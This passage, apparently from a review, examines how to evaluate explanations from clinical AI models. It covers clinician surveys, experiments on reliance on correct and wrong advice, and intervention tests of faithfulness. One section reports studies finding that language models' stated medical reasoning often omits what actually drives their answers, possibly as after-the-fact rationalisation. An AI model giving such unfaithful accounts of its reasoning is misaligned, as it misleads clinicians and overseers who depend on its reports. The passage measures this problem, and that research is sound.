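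The choice of models matters just as much. Pace and colleagues also reported clinicians' scores for two trees that keep the history summary separate from the decision. The one that summarises the history with another tree scored 6.3, and the one that uses a recurrent network scored 5.0. Among the four tree-based models, the clinicians' score has a correlation of −0.8 with fit, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which mainly reflects how well a model picks out the visits with a scan. The score's correlation with the number of parameters is −1, with smaller models always scoring higher, so the clinicians may have been responding mostly to size.

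Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect correlation has a 1 in 24 probability of arising by chance, or 1 in 12 if a perfectly reversed order also counts. No result from four models could establish how fit and interpretability are related. The argument from domain knowledge would be equally strong if the correlation had been 1.

### Scoring one tree and showing another

POETREE's row in the table combines results for two different trees. The clinicians' 8.3 is for a diagram with readable thresholds, while the AUROC of 0.62 is for the full tree, in which every split weighs all the inputs. The paper's appendix gives separate results for the readable versions:

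| Version of POETREE | AUROC on ADNI |
|---|---|
| Full tree | 0.62 |
| Simplified into thresholds after training | 0.59 |
| Trained with thresholds from the start | 0.56 |

The full tree's score of 0.62 is only slightly higher than the simplified tree's 0.59, with a margin of error of 0.01 on each figure. The recurrent network also scored 0.59, so only the full tree fits better than the network. The simplified tree is much easier to read than the network, but Pace and colleagues have not shown that any single tree has both advantages.

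To close the gap, they penalised additional weights more and more heavily during training, so that the full tree gradually resembled the simplified one. Both versions then had an AUROC of only 0.52, no better than the static tree. In the antibiotic data, which have eight measurements per visit, simplifying the tree to bare thresholds cut its accuracy from 79.9% to 75.9%.

Evaluators have to measure fit and interpretability on the same version of the model. A hospital that plans to print the simplified tree in a guideline needs the simplified tree's AUROC. If it plans to run the full tree and show doctors the diagram, the doctors should know that the diagram is an approximation and will sometimes classify a patient differently from the full tree, as in the example with the small hippocampus.

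INTERPOLE has a milder version of this problem. Its AUROC reflects the whole calculation, including the step from test results to beliefs. The triangle shows the beliefs and the borders but not that step, and clinicians in both surveys said they could not tell how the step worked.

### How healthcare studies usually ask

Small opinion surveys are normal in this field. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, analysed 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. They selected these from 274 papers on healthcare applications, excluding 84 of them because the researchers had not involved users.

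Half of the 82 studies were purely quantitative, typically using questionnaires with rating scales. Ten were purely qualitative, and 31 combined the two approaches. The studies had an average of 34.5 participants, but a few large studies raise that figure. Of the 41 quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those 21 list sample size as a limitation. Pace and colleagues say that a reliable result would need more participants.

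Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that 33 studies measured understanding, more than measured any other property. In 17 of them, the only evidence was participants' opinion of how well they understood. Three examined how participants thought the model worked, two with questionnaires and one with interviews. This surprised the reviewers, because people tend to overestimate their understanding.

They also argue that understanding an explanation is different from understanding the model behind it. In one study they cite, most of the experts found the charts easy to interpret and could pick out the major and minor factors, but did not understand how the model behaved. People may well be able to read the triangle without understanding the model, too.

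Only four of the 82 studies compared explanation methods with one another. The INTERPOLE and POETREE surveys did more than most to compare methods, and they also kept clinicians from knowing who had developed each one. Their weakness is that they relied on clinicians' opinions.

An experiment with a cancer risk calculator shows how much opinion and comprehension can differ. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. The participants read about invented patients and each patient's risk of stomach or gullet cancer, as calculated by QCancer, an algorithm for British general practice.

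Each prediction came with one of two kinds of explanation, occlusion or SHAP. Occlusion resets one fact about the patient to a healthy baseline and measures how much the predicted risk changes. SHAP, a widely used method, averages the effect of a fact over many combinations of the patient's other facts. The researchers showed SHAP as a chart, and occlusion as either a chart or a list of sentences.

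One invented patient is a 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily and has trouble swallowing. Her predicted risk is 31.9%. According to the occlusion explanation, difficulty swallowing raises it by 30.8 percentage points, her age by 28.7 and indigestion by 22.1. Each figure is how much her predicted risk would change if that one fact changed and everything else stayed the same. The figures aren't shares of her risk, so they can add up to more than 31.9 points, and these three total 81.6.

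Rago and colleagues tested whether participants knew this by offering four descriptions of the percentages, only one correct for each method. Guessing would give the correct answer 25% of the time. A typical medical student chose the correct description about 39% of the time for occlusion and 24% for SHAP. For the public, the figures were about 24% for occlusion and 32% for SHAP. Only the students' result for occlusion was reliably better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that the question may have been too hard.

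Yet both groups rated their own understanding between 5.5 and 6.8 out of ten on average. Most could also name the fact with the largest effect, but this only requires finding the longest bar or the biggest number, which they could do without knowing what the display meant.

The experiment also separated the effect of format from that of content. Participants felt they understood occlusion better than SHAP overall, but there was no clear difference when both were shown as charts. Members of the public rated occlusion about a point higher when it was presented in sentences than when the same information was in a chart, while medical students showed no such preference. INTERPOLE's survey could not separate format from content because it did not compare the triangle with an equally good drawing of the patient's history.

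### A survey that tests understanding

Suppose a memory clinic has fitted a simplified POETREE tree and INTERPOLE to its own records of MRI requests, and wants to know which one its doctors understand better. It should show both as diagrams of similar quality and calculate the AUROC of exactly the versions that the doctors see. It could then ask about each of them:

| What the clinic wants to know | Question for the doctor |
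|---|---|
| Preference | Which display would you rather use? |
| Felt understanding | How well do you understand this model, from 0 to 10? |
| Comprehension of the display | What does the position of this dot, or this threshold, mean? |
| Comprehension of the model | Does the model predict a scan for this new patient, and what change would reverse the prediction? |
| Medical correctness | Which parts of the model conflict with your reasons for ordering scans? |

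The clinic can get the right answers to the comprehension questions by running the model. But doctors could answer many of these questions correctly without looking at the model, because they know when they would order a scan themselves. The clinic should therefore include patients for whom the model's prediction departs from normal practice, since a doctor who predicts the model's unusual answer has probably understood the model.

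It helps to have clinicians rate how well they think they understand a model both before and after the comprehension questions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) did this in a study of group recommendations, using six test questions. A doctor whose rating drops from 8 to 5 after answering the questions has discovered a gap in their understanding that a single rating would have missed.

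The question about medical correctness has no answer key, so doctors should answer it in their own words and without conferring. If several object that scans are for ruling out tumours, the clinic has learned something about its model that ratings would not have revealed.

The survey also needs a model that is plausible but wrong. It could adapt a task from *Conversational Explanations* (2025), in which participants had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers that made the same decisions on five images and differed only in their explanations. The researchers had selected images for which the more accurate classifiers gave the more reasonable explanations, so participants could find the right answer by choosing whatever looked sensible. A medical survey should include some cases where that strategy fails.

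For example, the clinic could show doctors the model's predictions for ten patients and ask which of two trees made them. One tree is the real model. The other follows the published guidelines more closely but gives a different prediction for three of the patients. Doctors who can work through a tree will find the mismatches and choose the real one. If most choose the guideline-like tree, their high ratings for a model probably mean that they agree with it, and they may not notice when it departs from the guidelines.

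Nine doctors would be too few even for the question about preference. If 75% of all memory specialists prefer one display, a survey of nine has about a 30% chance of detecting that preference by the usual 5% standard, because at least eight of the nine would have to choose it. Surveying thirty doctors would raise the chance to 80%. Testing comprehension requires more doctors. If 60% of doctors can pass the test with one model and 80% with the other, and each doctor sees only one model, the clinic needs about 80 doctors in each group to detect the difference.

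A study can use fewer doctors if each one reads both models, in random order and with different patients. This also controls for differences in temperament. One study in the review found that people who are generally easy to satisfy were more satisfied with the explanations.

Most clinics could not recruit 80 memory specialists, or even 30. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend that researchers who expect few participants conduct a thorough qualitative study instead of a tiny quantitative one. Eight neurologists thinking aloud as they work through a decision tree could show where readers go wrong and which medical reasons the model lacks, although eight are too few to establish what share of neurologists understand it.

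## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

A doctor may understand a model well and still make no better decisions with its help. To find out whether an explanation improves care, researchers have to compare the decisions clinicians make with and without it. They have mostly done this with models that recommend a diagnosis or treatment. A policy model also makes such recommendations when a hospital uses it to turn clinicians' common choices into advice. In most of the experiments, the recommendation changed clinicians' decisions, but the explanation added little and did not reliably help them reject wrong advice.

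### Three conditions and some wrong advice

In the basic experiment, clinicians decide in three conditions: alone, with a model's recommendation, and with the recommendation plus an explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes one such experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. The explanation added 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, but without the second condition it would have seemed to add six.

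The test also needs to include cases where the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice and acknowledges this as a limitation. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes clinicians agree with it looks like an improvement, even a display that discourages them from thinking.

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measure it with two rates, after asking physicians to answer each question alone first:

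- When the physician was wrong and the model is right, how often does the physician switch to the model's answer?
- When the physician was right and the model is wrong, how often does the physician keep the original answer?

Ideally, both rates would be 100%. A physician who always follows the model scores 100% and 0%, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse.

An explanation can improve one rate and worsen the other. Suppose a hospital tests a model that recommends for or against antibiotics, and its doctors make the right decision this often:

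| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 80% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 60% | 40% |

The explanation makes doctors agree with the model more often in both rows. If the model is wrong for 10 patients in 100, doctors make 78 correct decisions without the explanation (72 + 6) and 85 with it (81 + 4). If the model is wrong for 40 patients, they make 72 correct decisions without it (48 + 24) and 70 with it (54 + 16). For an error rate e, the change in the share of correct decisions is:

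0.10 × (1 − e) − 0.20 × e

The explanation's net effect is zero when the model's error rate, e, is one third, so the same explanation could help in one hospital and do harm in another where the model makes more mistakes. Experimenters often include many wrong recommendations so that they have enough to study. If half the recommendations were wrong, this explanation would appear to cause a net loss of five points, even if it would help in practice. Researchers should therefore report results separately for correct and wrong advice.

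### Three early experiments with clinicians

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes an experiment that tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published it in 2023. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was to be the cause.

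The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One of these predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that influenced each prediction. For a biased model, the heat map might highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia. Clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73.0%, and the table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

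| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from biased models by about two points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may have reduced the harm a little, but they clearly did not eliminate it. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. In this study, that meant noticing the highlighted bone and working out that the model was using age as a shortcut.

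In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied how doctors choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, a decision that policy models often predict. Each of 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for 16 patients. For some patients they had no help, for others they saw the doses other doctors had prescribed, and for the rest they saw doses from the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system trained on MIMIC. The AI Clinician's doses came with or without a list of the patient features that most influenced them.

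When doctors saw the AI's recommended dose, they prescribed amounts of fluid that differed from the unaided doctors' by an average of 90 millilitres per hour. When they also saw the explanation, the average difference was 85 millilitres per hour. The explanation did not change the dose of blood-pressure drugs either. Several doctors said the features it listed did not seem physiologically plausible, so a better explanation might have had more influence.

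The doses from other doctors are the closest thing in these experiments to advice from a policy model. They changed the fluid dose by 70 millilitres per hour, which was not statistically significant. Doctors may be less influenced by their colleagues' habits than by an AI's recommendation, but the two sources also suggested different doses, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the source. Because nobody knows the right dose for these patients, the experiment could measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether it improved their decisions.

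In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) scored clinicians' antidepressant choices for invented patients against the ratings of five specialists, who had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient. A choice scored 1 if the specialists considered it among the best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor. The 220 participants, mostly psychiatrists, averaged 0.357 without help.

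The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong. They paired each with no explanation, a placebo sentence that mentioned only diagnosis codes, four features of the patient's history, or prescribing rules of thumb, such as choosing a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
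| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when they received wrong advice explained by patient features, the only combination significantly worse than no advice. Wrong advice without an explanation led to a score only 0.036 higher, and each figure is uncertain by about 0.05 either way, so the result doesn't prove that the explanation made wrong advice more persuasive. The experiment does show that none of the explanations made the clinicians good at using the advice. They scored 0.356 on average with the advice, but would have scored 0.667 by always following it.

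### Predicting a model without catching its errors

In these three experiments, the explanation accompanied a model that clinicians could not read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested a readable model instead in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public.

In the first experiment, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well. The predictions were identical in every version, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

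For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than other participants did. People who saw a model's weights were also less likely to correct the two prices it had inflated. An evaluator who tested only whether people could predict the model's output would therefore have preferred a display that made them worse at catching its mistakes.

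The later experiments suggest that people overlooked the extra bathrooms because they were busy with the weights. When participants estimated each price before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

This could happen to doctors too. A doctor studying the weights in an antibiotic model has less attention for the patient. A hospital could use the same remedies, asking for the doctor's own judgement first and flagging unusual patients. But doctors know much more about patients than most people know about apartment prices, and a lung specialist may notice a history of asthma without prompting.

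Expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises a dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, who gave participants explanations in several formats. Lay people tended to accept the AI's advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting it when it was wrong.

Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Neither study compared a readable model with an opaque one, so it is uncertain whether seeing a model's weights would make doctors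 miss more errors.

### Language models that explain their advice

Newer experiments use large language models, which can explain a recommendation in ordinary prose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases. One group worked alone, and three other groups had help from GPT-4, an old model by 2026. Of these three, one received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one received a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

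The group that saw the step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the unaided group and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's errors. This conclusion is more encouraging than the results of the earlier experiments, but the study's detailed results only partly support it.

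GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, so some of the improvement may have come from more accurate advice. The reasoning still appeared to help after the researchers adjusted for this difference. But it no longer had a significant effect when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

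The reasoning also didn't make radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than they were with the diagnosis alone:

| What GPT-4 provided | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The reasoning seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept good advice than a bare diagnosis did. It was no better than a bare diagnosis at helping them reject bad advice, though both did much better than the list of five. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete and so discourage doctors from considering anything else.

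Chanda and colleagues tested citing sources as another way to justify an answer. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question with references. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. They followed correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. These averages hide a large difference that depends on what they thought of the sources:

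| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Resisted CORA's wrong answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

The same pattern appears in the invented antibiotic example, where the explanation raised agreement with both correct and wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues that also fits this pattern. In that experiment, explanations from a language model made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though many of the explanations contained errors.

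The evidence that CORA's sources caused the difference is weaker, however. Every physician saw the sources, so there was no comparison with showing the answer alone. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have been more likely to think its sources supported it. And the physician was right and CORA wrong in only 48 decisions.

The same figures show that physicians also made errors by resisting correct advice. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these and the physicians' final answers were right in 141, so the physicians would have done better by always following CORA. That wouldn't be a safe policy for real patients, because multiple-choice questions suit language models unusually well. But clinicians who are careful to resist wrong advice can make more errors by rejecting correct advice than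 they avoid, especially as models improve.

### Useful explanations and influential ones

Asking clinicians how useful they found an explanation may not reveal how much it affected their decisions. In a study by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors rated the usefulness of explanations at about 2 out of 5 on average, but these ratings did not correlate with how closely each doctor followed the explained recommendations.

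Even more oddly, Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more useful but chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time. Those with no familiarity chose it 34% of the time. This difference may have more to do with the participants than with the advice. Picking one of the 24 rated drugs at random would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, so some of the self-described experts may not have read the cases carefully. The researchers recruited participants through social media and gave each a $20 gift card.

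Spitzer and colleagues' more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. Radiologists rated the three kinds of help from GPT-4 as about equally helpful, although those who saw step-by-step reasoning were almost 10 points more accurate than those who saw the list of five diagnoses. The preference surveys for INTERPOLE and POETREE therefore can't show which model would lead to better decisions.

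### Advice that doctors adapt

A doctor given a diagnosis by a model has a clear choice between following and rejecting it, but a doctor given a recommended dose can also move part of the way towards it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that this partial adjustment matters a great deal. Their model finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and recommends the treatment after which the fewest of them died.

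The researchers first checked the model with importance sampling. In records from 6,928 patients, its recommendations appeared better than the clinicians' decisions overall. They appeared worse for some kinds of complex patient, although those estimates were too uncertain to confirm this. Doctors are most likely to want help with complex cases.

Each of 228 critical care physicians then received up to six complex cases. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment without seeing the model's advice. The physicians decided one case without advice. In the others, they saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a few options to avoid.

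| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did not make significantly better decisions with any form of advice than without it. But those who saw a single recommendation did far better than if they had simply followed it, and significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. The researchers had expected less direct advice to give physicians more room to think. Instead, several found conflicting options frustrating, while one said that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

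The treatments form a grid, with fluids on one axis and blood-pressure drugs on the other. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it chose a treatment next to it in 39% of decisions, compared with 26% for unaided physicians in the same cases. These neighbouring treatments were much more often the best choice than treatments further away. A study that recorded only whether physicians followed the recommendation would have counted all these neighbouring choices as rejections.

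Some physicians followed the advice uncritically. Those who received advice chose the exact treatment recommended in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% for unaided physicians, and the increase was no smaller when the advice was poor. The experiment didn't test explanations, so it can't show whether they would have helped physicians adapt the advice or only given them more to read.

### Time pressure and real patients

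All of these clinicians worked through written cases or images, with no other patients waiting and no one harmed by their mistakes. In a busy clinic, doctors might follow more wrong advice because they lack time to check it, or ignore more good advice because they lack time to read it, and we can't tell from studies like these which is more likely.

Simulations are somewhat closer to practice than written cases. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined a mannequin in a mock intensive care unit while a researcher played the bedside nurse and asked for prescriptions. In another simulation of sepsis care, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion, so recommendations also influence decisions outside written cases.

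The best evidence from practice points to the opposite problem, good advice that clinicians don't follow. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language model from April to July 2025. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The model checks their notes as they work. According to an earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), it shows a green light if no action is needed, yellow for advice and red if the clinician should review the decision.

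Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it completely in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in 28.4% of cases. Experiments that include many wrong recommendations draw attention to clinicians who trust a model too much, but in these clinics, an explanation that only raised agreement might have done more good than harm.

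Another trial also found no sign that physicians copied an AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers trained a classifier to tell from a physician's notes whether the physician had received help from the chatbot, and the classifier did little better than chance.

Neither trial compared advice with and without an explanation. A hospital could make this comparison by showing the explanation to a random half of its clinicians, but patient outcomes would be a poor way to measure the effect. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, the hospital would need about 11,000 patients in each group to detect a fall to 1.5%, and more if each clinician treats many patients.

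Reviewing clinicians' decisions would require fewer patients, but wrong advice may be rare. In the Kenyan review, the experts judged 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice to be unsafe or inappropriate. To detect an increase from 50% to 70% in how often clinicians reject such advice, a hospital would need about 90 examples in each group. At the Kenyan rate, it would have to review more than 4,000 alerts to find them. It can't ethically add examples by deliberately giving wrong advice about real patients, so experiments with simulated patients will remain necessary for testing whether an explanation helps clinicians catch a model's mistakes.

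## Testing whether an explanation describes what the model does

An explanation can persuade a clinician, and even improve the clinician's decisions, without correctly describing how the model reached its output. To check whether an explanation is accurate, researchers change the facts it cites and see whether the output changes. This test is simple but easy to misread, and recent studies of clinical language models have found mixed results.

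### A right answer with the wrong reason

Suppose a hospital's neural network recommends antibiotics for a patient with a temperature of 39.2 °C, a high white cell count and a cough. The patient has bacterial pneumonia, so the recommendation is correct. The network's explanation cites the fever and the white cell count, which a doctor would find plausible.

The network, however, has learned a shortcut. Doctors who order blood cultures usually prescribe antibiotics soon afterwards, and the network's recommendation depends almost entirely on the culture order in this patient's record. The explanation is not faithful because it leaves out that order.

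An explanation is stable if it stays the same when someone repeats the query or rewords the record without changing the facts. This one could be stable, citing fever and white cell count every time, and still misdescribe what the network does.

The shortcut would do harm when a doctor has not yet suspected an infection. With no culture order in the record, the network's output would be against antibiotics for a patient with the same fever and white cell count, and a doctor who had relied on its earlier explanations would have no warning.

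### Changing the facts and running the model again

An intervention test could expose the shortcut in four steps:

1. Run the model on the original record, and note its probability and the facts that the explanation cites.
2. Change or remove one cited fact, leave everything else alone, and run the model again.
3. Do the same with facts that the explanation does not cite.
4. Compare the sizes of the changes, and repeat the test on many patients.

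For the patient with pneumonia, the results might look like this:

| Change to the record | Does the explanation cite it? | Probability of antibiotics | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.90 | |
| Temperature lowered to 37.0 °C | yes | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| White cell count set to normal | yes | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Cough removed | no | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Culture order removed | no | 0.38 | 0.52 |

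Changing a cited fact shifts the probability by 0.04 on average, and changing an uncited fact shifts it by 0.28. If the explanation were faithful, the cited facts should have the larger effect. An evaluator who changed only the cited facts would have seen two small effects and might have concluded that the model was robust. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so the evaluator should run the unchanged record several times to measure how much the output varies.

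The test needs the model's probabilities because a fall from 0.90 to 0.55 is large but leaves the recommendation unchanged. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in a score that counts a failure only when the answer changes and the explanation omits the cause. If the answer changes in 2 of 100 cases and the explanation omits the cause both times, the score is still 98%.

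A model could avoid omissions by citing every fact in the record, so *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) measures the correlation between how much a fact affects the output and whether the explanation mentions it. To score well, an explanation has to include the influential facts and leave out the others.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) includes a comparison with uncited text. Three models predicted from a clinical trial's protocol whether the trial would finish or stop early. Two were language models that quoted the passages behind their predictions. The third was a logistic regression on the clinical concepts present in the protocol, and its explanation listed the five concepts that contributed most.

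Deleting the passages cited for the regression changed its prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages of the same length. Among the language models, the ratio was only 1.4 for deepseek-v4-flash and 1.2 for GPT-5.6-terra. In 37% of protocols, deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability after Shen removed all the evidence it had cited. When the models predicted the number of participants instead, all three ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9.

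The regression can also be used to check the test, because its explanation is exact. The log odds of its prediction are the sum of the concepts' weights and a constant. Yet deleting the cited passages moved the prediction in the expected direction in only 79% of protocols. One likely reason is that a concept counts as present if it appears anywhere in the protocol, so it can still be present after one passage is deleted. Even an exact explanation may therefore fail this test.

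### Correlated findings and impossible patients

Medical records contain many facts that carry the same information. Suppose a model recommends a blood transfusion and its explanation correctly cites low haemoglobin. An evaluator removes the haemoglobin, but the predicted probability hardly changes because the haematocrit is still in the record. The test then wrongly suggests that the explanation is unfaithful. Removing only the haematocrit would also change little, so the evaluator must remove both to see that the model relies on the red cell measurements.

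In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed related test results together. Their system, Decision2Care, gives a probability for every diagnosis instead of writing out its reasons, and takes about two seconds per patient, so they could rerun it many times. Lipase and amylase rise in the blood when the pancreas is inflamed. Among 37 pancreatitis patients tested for both enzymes, removing the two results lowered diagnostic accuracy by 54 percentage points. Removing any other source of information, including the imaging reports, did not change accuracy.

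Changing one fact can also produce a record of a patient who could not exist. If an evaluator lowers the temperature to 37.0 °C but the notes still describe shaking chills and a high fever, the contradiction may change the model's output. Deleting a fact can add misleading information too. In the pneumonia records described earlier, a missing urea test was a sign that the patient looked well.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that an existing method for automatically editing records produced medically inconsistent breast cancer patients. They instead compared pairs of real patients who differed in at most two recorded features. This avoids impossible combinations, but when two features differ, the comparison can't show which one changed the output.

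### Post hoc scores for each input

A post hoc attribution gives each input a score for its influence on a prediction. An evaluator can test it by removing the inputs with the highest scores and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number at random.

Attribution methods face the same two problems because they also alter inputs. SHAP averages over combinations of values, some of which hardly ever occur, such as a normal haemoglobin with a very low haematocrit. LIME, another common method, fits a simple linear formula to the model's predictions for slightly altered versions of one patient's data. Because the formula gives each finding a separate weight, it can't represent findings that matter only in combination.

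In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) raise the further objection that such scores show which features mattered but not what the model has learned about them. A high score for age in an antibiotic model might reflect a real risk of infection or a local habit of prescribing antibiotics more readily to older patients.

A decision tree doesn't need an attribution, because the path a patient follows through the tree is the calculation. This holds only if the tree shown is the one that made the prediction, and the simplified version of POETREE was not.

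### Six language models and 150 exam questions

Language models can write out reasons for an answer, but the text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models gave their reasoning, a list of key clinical concepts, an answer and a confidence rating.

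The researchers tested stability by asking each question ten times and measuring how similar the reasoning was in meaning. They tested faithfulness by removing each of five cited concepts from the question, one at a time, and recording how often the answer changed. They tested robustness by rewording each question three times without changing its content and recording how often the answer stayed the same.

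| Model | Correct answers | Same answer when repeated | Similarity of repeated reasoning (maximum 1) | Same answer after rewording | Cited concepts whose removal changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 92% | 0.89 | 84% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 83% | 0.83 | 70% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 92% | 0.66 | 86% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 91% | 0.88 | 86% | 13% |
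| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 73% | 0.79 | 49% | 28% |

Bolla and colleagues conclude that only 23.3% of cited concepts were causally necessary, although the figures in their table average 25%. They also find that three common signs of reliability are misleading:

- **Accuracy:** removing a cited concept changed 21% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones.
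- **Consistency:** the more often a model repeated its answer to a question, the lower its faithfulness score, with a rank correlation of −0.47.
- **Consensus:** two models gave the same answer to 81% of questions on average, but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts.

They explain the first two results by suggesting that models often reach correct, consistent answers through shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that an easy question usually contains several clues to the same answer, so removing one leaves enough to get it right. A doctor who recognised a heart attack from five classic signs would still recognise it from four. The results for MiniMax-M2.5 fit this explanation, since removing a concept changed its answer 3.5% of the time on easy questions and 38% on hard ones.

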